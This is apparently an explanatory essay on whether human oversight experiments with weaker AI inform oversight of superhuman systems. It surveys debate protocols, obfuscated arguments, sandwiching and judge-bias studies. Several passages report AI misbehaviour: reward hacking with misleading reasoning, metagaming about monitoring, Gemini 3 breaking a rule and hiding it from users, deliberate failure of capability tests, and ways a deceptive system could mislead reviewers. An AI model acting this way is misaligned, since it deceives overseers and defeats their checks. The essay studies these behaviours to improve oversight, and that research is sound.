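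A model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises the reasoning directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models with a common penalty for drifting far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat, but their written reasoning was about actually solving the problem. Avoiding Google's mistake would therefore not be enough to keep the reasoning trustworthy.

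More capable models do not necessarily cheat less. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks, then applied the same tricks to new tasks. The models used these tricks more often as they became more capable, and other models could learn them too. Although the cheating carried over to new tasks and models, a judge's rate of catching it might not.

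### Do capable systems behave differently under observation?

If a system behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, people's success at overseeing it in tests may be weak evidence that they can oversee it elsewhere. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, a system that believes nobody is watching is like an age group missing from the Los Angeles experiment. Every study involves some kind of observation, so reweighting the results cannot produce a figure for that case.

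OpenAI reports an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which a model goes beyond the scenario it was given and reasons about how people might be scoring or monitoring it. The increase appeared in games, ability tests and alignment tests. OpenAI doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model would need to do it to get around monitoring or training.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Google's Gemini 3 broke a rule in 80% of runs, and the other models tested broke it in 65% to 100%. In some runs Gemini 3 recognised that it might be in a test and broke the rule anyway. It also concealed the violation from the user while discussing the concealment in its written reasoning. Overseers could have caught the violation by reading that reasoning, but from the final answers alone the model would have appeared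 to follow the rule.

Evidence from models' written reasoning depends on models continuing to write down what they are considering. OpenAI warns that metagaming may stop being visible there. In September 2026, a TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that allows a model to do some of its thinking outside the usual sequence of steps. If people successfully oversee one generation of models by reading its reasoning, that may be weak evidence that they can oversee a generation whose reasoning is partly hidden.

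Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by planting the faults themselves. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, the vendor inserted the dangerous commands, so the finding that testers blocked only 13.6% of them didn't depend on any model's behavior. The hospital could run a similar experiment to measure how often its pharmacists notice a planted fault in the ordering system. But a superhuman system trying to harm patients might introduce much subtler faults than the researchers would, so planting faults addresses the problem with the third premise but raises the problem with the first.

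Open Philanthropy took another approach to the problem in its 2025 request, asking for tests of whether a model could hide dangerous behaviour if it tried, regardless of whether it does. If a model clearly lacks the ability, researchers have less reason to worry that it is only pretending to behave well. But a sufficiently capable model might fail such a test on purpose, so the tests are most informative when a model passes them, or while models are still too weak to fake failure.

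### What can people measure without an answer key?

If a system outperforms every expert, researchers may not know which answers are right. In that case, they could not score the pharmacists' verdicts on the dosing program or measure the mix of faults in the new setting, which Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires. The fourth premise is therefore a problem even for researchers who know what is likely to have changed.

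The right answer is sometimes unknown when people make a decision but can be found later. A hospital could compare patients' health under the old and new dosing methods, then score its pharmacists' earlier judgments. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check an argument that no person could follow. Researchers could measure how well people judge superhuman work in such cases, but they would have to assume that the results apply to work nobody can check. The results may overstate how well people would judge that work, because the features that make an error easy to score may also make it easy to notice.

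The fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because researchers can sometimes show that oversight is failing even without an answer key. Suppose two pharmacists each mark the same 100 dosing decisions as safe or unsafe, and they disagree about 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 15 mistakes each on average. They may also both be wrong about some of the 70 decisions they agree on, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal those mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

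### Failures carry over more readily than successes

Even if all four premises are true, a failure found with a weak system is often better evidence about stronger systems than a success is. Suppose today's AI can write an interaction fault that pharmacists almost never notice. A more capable AI could write the same fault, and others that today's AI could never think of. If its goals or training lead it to try to get a fault past the pharmacists, it has at least one good way to do so. But if the pharmacists catch every fault that today's AI writes, they haven't shown that they can catch the faults that only the more capable AI could write.

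The argument depends on the pharmacists having the same training, time and tools as before, because a new AI assistant might catch the fault they used to miss. It is also about what a system could do, which may differ from what it usually does. Open Philanthropy expected models to make fewer blunders as they improved, and missing a high share of them may not matter much once they are rare. The failures that carry over best are those a more capable system would still have some reason to produce.

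This reply is compatible with all four premises but limits what follows from them. They are good reasons to doubt a study in which people successfully oversee a weak model, but much weaker reasons to dismiss one in which they fail. If a company plans to keep a superhuman system safe by having employees approve its commands, the 13.6% figure is evidence against the plan, and the company would have to explain why its employees would do better than the testers.

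### The same people will be doing the overseeing

A pharmacist who reviews a dosing program has the same memory she had when she reviewed a thirty-line program, and she still gets tired. When Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of two populations, they mark each place where the causes might differ and assume that everything unmarked works the same way in both. A diagram of AI oversight would need many marks on the AI's side and fewer on the human side.

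A cause can therefore carry over even if the size of its effect does not. In the table, each new version of the AI lowered the pharmacists' overall score, but their ability to spot each kind of fault stayed the same. People's tendency to watch reliable automation less carefully could carry over in the same way. If it does, we could expect people to check a superhuman system too little when it is nearly always right, but we could not use the tendency to predict how often they would check it.

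This reply weakens the first premise, because whether the research carries over depends on why people catch fewer errors. Findings on reviewing under time pressure should still apply if the pharmacists mainly run short of time, but they probably won't help if the pharmacists have enough time and don't understand the biology. The reply doesn't affect the second and fourth premises, because training can still exploit any weakness the pharmacists have, and somebody still has to measure the result.

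The third premise also limits what carries over from studies of assistive tools. Suppose pharmacists catch more faults when an AI highlights the lines it rates least certain. This is partly because highlighting directs people's attention, and that effect should carry over. But the benefit also depends on the AI highlighting the right lines. A deceptive system could highlight harmless lines to draw the pharmacists' attention away from a fault.

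### Near-human systems come first

Findings from weaker systems may matter for superhuman ones even if they don't fully carry over. Open Philanthropy wanted techniques that could work on superintelligence, but it also wanted to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control, in case companies and governments soon gave them important work. It expected that such agents could do AI research and might speed up progress to far beyond the human level. People overseeing these agents would then also oversee the development of the agents' successors.

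*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight an AI research process needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen or narrow this gap. Suppose a laboratory's AI agents run ten times as many experiments as its staff used to. If the staff check the same number as before, they check a much smaller share. If the agents also produce good monitoring tools, the staff may be able to check more. Even then, they may not do it, because the company may decide that checking costs too much or may neglect it.

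Redwood Research makes a similar point about the accidental training at Anthropic. It expects people to have less time to check each piece of AI work as the amount grows, though the work may be careless or untrustworthy, and it thinks mistakes like this would be dangerous with more powerful systems. Studies of how staff notice such mistakes, and which ones they miss, could therefore affect how later systems turn out, even if none of the findings applied directly to overseeing those systems.

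This argument does not challenge any of the four premises for systems far beyond human ability. It depends on a period when near-human systems do important work and people can still correct them. If that period is very short, or companies leave people out of the process, the studies will have less chance to help. Near-human systems could also cause some of the problems the premises describe. In the Google run, for example, the training signal was imperfect and the model was well short of superhuman.

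### The missing answer key affects research without people too

Burns and colleagues wanted to study the gap between people and superhuman models before such models exist. They replaced the human overseer with a weak model, trained a stronger model on its labels, and measured how well the stronger model performed. This setup lets researchers choose the size of the gap between overseer and system, and experiments go faster because they don't involve people.

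But Burns and colleagues also needed an answer key. They acknowledge in a footnote that they used the true answers for scientific purposes, and that nobody will have these for superhuman tasks that people can't evaluate. They also checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until later. Anyone who rejects a human-participant study because superhuman tasks will have no answer key should reject this experiment for the same reason.

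Replacing people with models also creates new reasons why findings might not carry over. Burns and colleagues point out that weak models may make different mistakes from people. A superhuman model will probably know a lot about human behavior, so it may imitate human errors more easily than their strong model imitated a weak model's. Their strong model had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to bring out, and superhuman knowledge won't appear in human writing in the same way.

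This reply doesn't refute any of the four premises, but it means the fourth is no longer a reason to prefer experiments on models to experiments on people. A funder might still choose the model experiments because they are cheap or because they allow a wider capability gap. Studies of people have the advantage that the overseers make human mistakes. Theorists can do without an answer key by proving that a procedure works, but they usually assume something about the judge, such as that she can settle a small enough question correctly. Finding out whether that is true of people requires testing them.

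## Debate experiments with people in every role

Debate, in which the pharmacist would watch two copies of a model argue, depends on such an assumption about the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two AI debaters take turns making short statements for opposing answers, a human judge who knows less than they do picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could reach answers she could not have found alone.

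The proposal included a mathematical argument that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly and the judge is like a fast algorithm that can only check simple things. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The argument doesn't account for real judges getting bored, misreading questions or falling for confident talk.

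### Why Irving and Askell wanted human debaters

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, mainly because no AI system at the time could hold a worthwhile debate in ordinary language. With people in every role, researchers could start studying the judge at once, and social scientists could run the experiments without knowing any machine learning.

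They also thought that findings about people would last. Nobody knew how capable AI would become, when, or how developers would train it by then, so a result about one training method might soon be obsolete, but the judge would still be a person. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," they wrote, and they expected lessons about human judges to carry over in part even if another method replaced debate.

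This answers the transfer claim directly but cautiously. It appears in a list of reasons to worry about the research, and in the next item Irving and Askell call it "a hard ask" to find results that still hold once future AIs replace the human debaters. They thought a finding that one debate format beats another might last longer than any particular accuracy figure, and that a failure would be easier to believe than a success.

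Irving and Askell cared so much about the judge because they thought debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who changes her mind when someone points out her bias will end up with better answers than she started with, but one who welcomes anything that flatters her bias will reward the debater who flatters it, and training will then produce more flattery. They guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people are above it.

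One of their informal trials shows how a human debater can spoil the experiment. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One tells the truth about it and the other lies. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute to an ever smaller patch of the picture. But a judge could also catch the liar by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since people find it hard to lie that fast. An AI might not find it hard, so a result obtained this way would reflect a limitation of human liars rather than how well debate works.

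### Physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI that included Irving ran human debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how they settled on short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

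The team reported no accuracy figures. They began with free-form debates judged by workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but these judges rushed. They then tried very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters, and the debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from the weak part of their case.

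The team responded with a new format in which debaters broke their arguments into separate claims and chose one to dispute, then did the same with that claim. Whoever won the last, narrowest dispute won the debate. Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague words. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, a debater could say that "the iceberg" displaces more water once the air escapes, and switch between meaning the ice alone and the ice plus the air, depending on which part of the argument was being challenged. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could stand in.

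The team mostly tested the rules on themselves, and in at least one debate Barnes argued both sides, so their work can't be used to estimate how often judges go wrong. But they were looking for ways to cheat, and one dishonest strategy that keeps working is enough to show that a set of rules is flawed.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The new rules did not stop one strategy. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the hospital's dosing program is unsafe, and both debaters know this from the results of a trial. The dishonest debater says it is safe and offers two claims:

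1. The liver removes most of the drug from the body.
2. If the liver removes most of the drug, the doses are safe.

Neither debater knows how the body gets rid of the drug. If the liver doesn't do it, claim 1 is false. If the liver does, claim 2 is false, because the doses are unsafe. So exactly one claim is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater has to pick one to dispute, with a 50% chance of picking the wrong one if both possibilities are equally likely.

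The dishonest debater can then defend either claim with another fact that neither debater knows. Two rounds of splitting give four claims and ten rounds give 1,024, but only one of them is false in each case. An honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim after ten rounds. Almost every time, the judge will find that the last claim is true and declare the dishonest debater the winner.

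The honest debater can protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same protest about a long argument that is sound. In both cases the judge finds nothing wrong with the step she checks and hears from one side that some other step is wrong. If she believes such protests, she will reject good arguments, and if she ignores them, she will accept bad ones. She could check all 1,024 claims, but debate is meant to spare her that work.

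Barnes had run into this in 2019 with a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was sure that without friction they would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther, and she couldn't find the mistake in it.

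Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The method is to keep choosing sub-claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. Theorists had raised the general worry several years earlier. The human debates showed that the situation comes up often in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments look much like honest ones.

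Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees of claims, and each tree had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 74%.

No language model took part in these experiments, and the problem does not depend on what models could do in 2020. It arises whenever making a plausible argument is easier than finding the mistake in it. A more capable honest debater would find some of the flaws, but an equally capable opponent could build bigger arguments. The finding is therefore a good candidate to apply to superhuman systems, probably better than anything the team could have learned by testing the models of the day.

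Barnes and Christiano had not systematically checked whether other experts could spot the flaws in these arguments. They were also less sure how much the strategy helped in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can use simpler tricks. And the fact that people can build these arguments on purpose doesn't mean that training would lead a model to use them.

### A debate protocol built around the problem

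One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, that version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning was short. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the debaters' jobs instead:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer down into smaller claims.
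2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

Instead of having to find the flaw, Bob can now give each of the claims about the liver a 50% chance. An argument that needs both claims has at most a 50% chance of being sound, so Alice has to show that one of his numbers is wrong. She doesn't know how the body removes the drug either, so she would be guessing. The dishonest side therefore no longer wins when nobody can find the flaw, as it did under the old rules, but loses.

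Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can win against any Bob. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, an honest Bob can win on average, even when she has hidden the flaw in her argument from herself as well as from him. The amount of computation he needs is comparable to hers.

A suitable argument is what they call stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't much affect the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and needs all of them. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the chance that the whole argument holds drops to about 37%. The same change hardly affects an argument that rests on 100 tests if any 80 of them would be enough. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses and the protocol rejects the true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues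 accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer.

The proof also assumes that, whichever answer is right, there is an argument for it whose steps a person could check. And it assumes that training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which Bob plays nearly his best against Alice's strategy and she can't do much better knowing that he will. The first version, from June 2025, defined this kind of stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error in a revision dated July 2026.

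The proof also treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. Experiments are needed to test both this assumption and whether arguments about real questions are stable. OpenAI's physics debates are discouraging about stability, since an argument that requires a judge to be 99% sure of dozens of claims would fail if she had small doubts about each. But Alice needs only one stable argument for each question, and in 2020 nobody had a reason to look for one.

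### Debates about short stories

Other researchers, most of them at New York University, tested debate on questions about short stories, mostly science fiction. The questions have known answers. The stories are too long to read quickly, so the debaters can easily know more than the judge.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and 194 judges to choose between them. The judges had 90 seconds to look at a story of about 5,000 words. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68% of the time with only the story and 73% when they also saw quotations picked by the writers. Adding the arguments to the quotations didn't improve accuracy further, and the judges were right 72% of the time. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said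 they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* tested whether judges do better when they see each side answer the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, kept the best 16 of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

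Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. The judge saw only the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter.

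This is consistent with the null results because the comparison is different. Judges who could skim the story did fairly well without any debaters, but without access to it they would have been guessing. Michael and colleagues showed that judges do better with two opposed experts than with one untrustworthy expert, which is closer to the position of someone supervising an AI that knows more than she does. They also used practised debaters and live questioning, so it's hard to say which change mattered most.

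The evidence is not very strong. The researchers added the single-adviser sessions several months into the project, when some of the participants had changed. Michael and colleagues argue that debate gets better as debaters become more skilled, while a single adviser becomes more dangerous. If true, this trend would be good news for overseeing superhuman systems. But they infer it from a comparison with GPT-4. Judges were 78% accurate when GPT-4 debated and 80% accurate when it advised, and neither figure differed significantly from the one for humans in the same role.

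These debates also don't show that the obfuscated arguments problem is rare. A judge can often settle a dispute about a story with a well-chosen quotation, whereas the physics questions required long chains of reasoning. Michael and colleagues attributed only 4% of the wrong verdicts to a debate that was too hard to follow. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence, and in 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. They acknowledge that their debaters may not have discovered every dishonest strategy that could win.

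### Do a judge's biases outlast the arguments?

By 2026 models could argue well enough themselves, which removed Irving and Askell's main reason for using human debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between models raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Researchers can now test Irving and Askell's other reason, that the judge stays the same when models replace human debaters. If it holds, the judge's weaknesses should show up whether people or models write the arguments.

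In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where people wrote the arguments, judges slightly favoured longer ones. Every ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose that side, although right and wrong arguments were equally long on average. Four years later, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models write debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The team then rewrote one side to exploit a known bias by making it longer, adding jargon or logical fallacies, or relying on whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

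The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimate for length alone was 11.1 points, but none of the four biases had a statistically significant effect by itself. The preference for longer arguments is in the same direction with human and model writers, but the 2026 result for length could be chance, so this gives only limited support for the constant judge.

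Judges also did better when the honest side spoke first, getting 63% right compared with 41% when it spoke second. This could be another stable human weakness, or the two stories in which the honest side went first may have been easier. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and in each story the same side always opened.

Even if the biases persist, the size of their effect may change. Liu and colleagues told the models which tricks to use, and kept only the rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. A debater trained on people's verdicts could find its own tricks. About 30% of the participants correctly identified which side had been using a trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Fewer people might notice a better debater's tricks, so the 8.6 points could underestimate the effect for superhuman systems.

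## Experiments with people judging models that know more than they do

A person can also supervise a model that knows more than she does without a debate, by questioning it herself or by reading its answer and trying to check it. Researchers have tested both methods with human participants, and one early success was not repeated in a harder test.

Many of these experiments use a version of sandwiching, Cotra's setup in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result. The non-experts stand in for the people who may one day oversee a superhuman system. They have to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help or writing.

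A hospital pharmacist could play the non-expert if the questions were about surgery. She would ask the AI which operation a patient needs, question it however she liked, and then make a decision. Surgeons would grade her decision, so the researchers would know if the AI had talked her into a mistake she hadn't noticed.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, turned this idea into a procedure. Non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts then score its performance, and if the score is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. They hope to find a method dependable enough that non-experts could succeed with it on a new task the first time, with no experts to correct them.

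Sandwiching differs from superhuman oversight in several ways. Somebody can already do the task, so a surgeon could probably explain the right answer to the pharmacist in an afternoon, whereas nobody could explain the biology behind the new dosing program. The researchers can also try again after a failure. And the model's wrong answers usually result from a lack of knowledge rather than an attempt to deceive the pharmacist. Debate partly addresses this last difference, since one debater has to argue for the wrong answer.

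### Eight people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The model was far less capable than current chat assistants. Five people answered high-school to professional-level exam questions from a test called MMLU. Another five answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Every question had four choices, and each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 without it.

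| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did without it. When the researchers combined the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the scores rose to 78% and 86%.

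Participants wrote in their notes that they had learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each of the four choices separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model would contradict itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in one important way, because participants saw the right answer after each question. This seems to have taught them little, since their average accuracy rose only 0.7% between the first and second half of the assisted questions. The researchers also dropped one person from each group, leaving eight, because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help. Someone who already beats the model can't represent a weak overseer, but dropping these two also removed the people the model was least likely to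 help.

People's combined answers were sometimes wrong even at the highest possible confidence, 99%. At that level, 19% of the answers to exam questions and 12% of the answers to story questions were wrong. Bowman and colleagues did not think their results showed that chatting with a model would be good enough to oversee more capable systems.

### What the people knew and the model didn't

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the records of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had helped people, longer conversations might have ended in better answers.

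Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. For a rough calculation, suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among the four choices for the rest. Alone, she scores 43% plus a quarter of 57%, or about 57%. The model also scores 57%, and its mistakes are unrelated to what she knows. With this strategy, she scores 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 75%, which is what Bowman's participants scored.

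The calculation shows that people could have produced the whole gain on the exam questions without judging whether an argument was sound. The close match doesn't prove that they used this strategy. Questions that people find easy are probably easier for the model too, which would lower the total, while prompting the model better would raise it.

It also shows why the advantage would shrink. On these assumptions, the person's advantage over the model is the share of answers she knows multiplied by the share the model gets wrong. That comes to 18 percentage points with a model that is right 57% of the time, about 4 points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. A better model will probably stop making mistakes first on the things that ordinary people know. The advantage would then shrink even faster, and it would disappear once the model knew everything the person knows.

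The reanalysis has two weaknesses. People probably talk longer about questions they are struggling with, so difficulty could explain both the long conversations and the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the story questions, where people could check quotations against the text. Checking evidence might remain useful with a model that knows far more than the person does, provided she can understand the evidence.

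### 192 people and a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people's own knowledge would help little. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 online participants received one question on each subject. The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three correctly when they asked it directly.

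Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and gave new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The instructions also included techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts and clearing the conversation. Half of the participants began by reading two arguments from the model, one for each answer, which made their task somewhat like judging a one-round debate.

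Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% of the time afterwards. But they would have scored 75% if they had simply accepted the model's original answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). People who had read both arguments scored 73%, and those who hadn't scored 69%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference either.

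The arguments did help when the model's original answer was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed. In those cases, people who had read both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer in general, which is a disadvantage when that answer is right.

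Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model had supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work on a model that lies competently, or one whose false beliefs fit together. The technique works only while the model makes mistakes that give it away, which is the kind of condition Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list.

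Among studies with human participants, this is the most direct evidence that a published success in scalable oversight did not hold in a later experiment. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a wider knowledge gap. The model was right more often than Bowman's, the questions covered more specialized subjects, and people answered four questions with the model's help instead of 100. With that much practice, some of Bowman's participants may simply have become good at questioning a chatbot. But overseers of a superhuman system will also face subjects they don't know and a model that is usually right, so the later experiment is closer to their situation.

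### Checking an answer after reading it

The participants in that experiment had little time and no outside sources. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read a written answer by GPT-4, and gave a second probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They could not use other AI systems.

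Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to look into. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had chosen one version, claiming that its verb meant "cry" rather than "scream". One of its suggestions was to look up both verbs.

The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.19), and neither group beat GPT-4. Among the first 67 people, the group with suggestions did slightly worse. That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer on most of the questions. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better assistant might have helped more.

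Searching the web also made participants more confident in wrong answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, they moved towards its answer after reading it and further towards it after searching, though not as far as when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what you already believe. A freelancer might check three claims in GPT-4's argument, find that two are true, and become more confident, even though the argument depended on the third.

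The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of bias. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, were right 73% of the time. If two sources are each right about three quarters of the time, someone who has both will do no better than with one, unless they can tell which source to trust when the two disagree. An unbiased person could therefore have scored 74% too. Growing confidence in a wrong answer is harder to explain without bias, although misleading web pages could also have contributed.

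Two of those ten people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had read GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer holds back good researchers, but the possibility matters for oversight because someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth will usually know what it has claimed, or be able to guess, before she starts.

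Open Philanthropy funded this research on how well people judge models that know more than they do.

### Advisers and debaters who argue better

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the model becomes better at persuading. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. Either two copies of a model debated the answer, or a single copy advised the judge and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The models could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

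Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between GPT-4 Turbo debaters, 78% after hearing a single GPT-4 Turbo adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When judges erred after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The team varied persuasiveness by having models write up to 32 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to win over a judge. In debates, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, and the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. With a single adviser, judges were less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive, and the adviser gained most when arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that existing training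 had already made the models good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

This result could help predict what happens with superhuman systems, but the judge in these comparisons was GPT-4 Turbo. The human judges' results fit the same pattern, since debate helped them more than an adviser did. But they saw debaters of only one strength, so their results can't show whether people would do better or worse as the debaters improved.

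The verified quotations also matter, since accuracy fell in further tests with an AI judge when the models could argue but not quote. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, whereas a dispute about unknown biology can't be settled by looking up a passage.

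### When people already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions, whereas judges of short stories start with no opinion about the answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those beliefs. Each person judged specific claims, such as how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o served as a debater or a single adviser and could cite scientific sources.

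People's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate and fell from 61% to 60% after a session with one adviser. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream beliefs, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing an adviser. Sceptics were right 69% and 64% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adviser did the most damage when it argued against people who were initially right. In 140 such sessions, people kept the right answer only 49% of the time. Sceptics kept it more often (61%) than people with mainstream beliefs (40%), perhaps because people who distrust official sources are also harder for a confident AI to persuade, but the study did not test this. Debate offered some protection. People with mainstream beliefs switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with an adviser.

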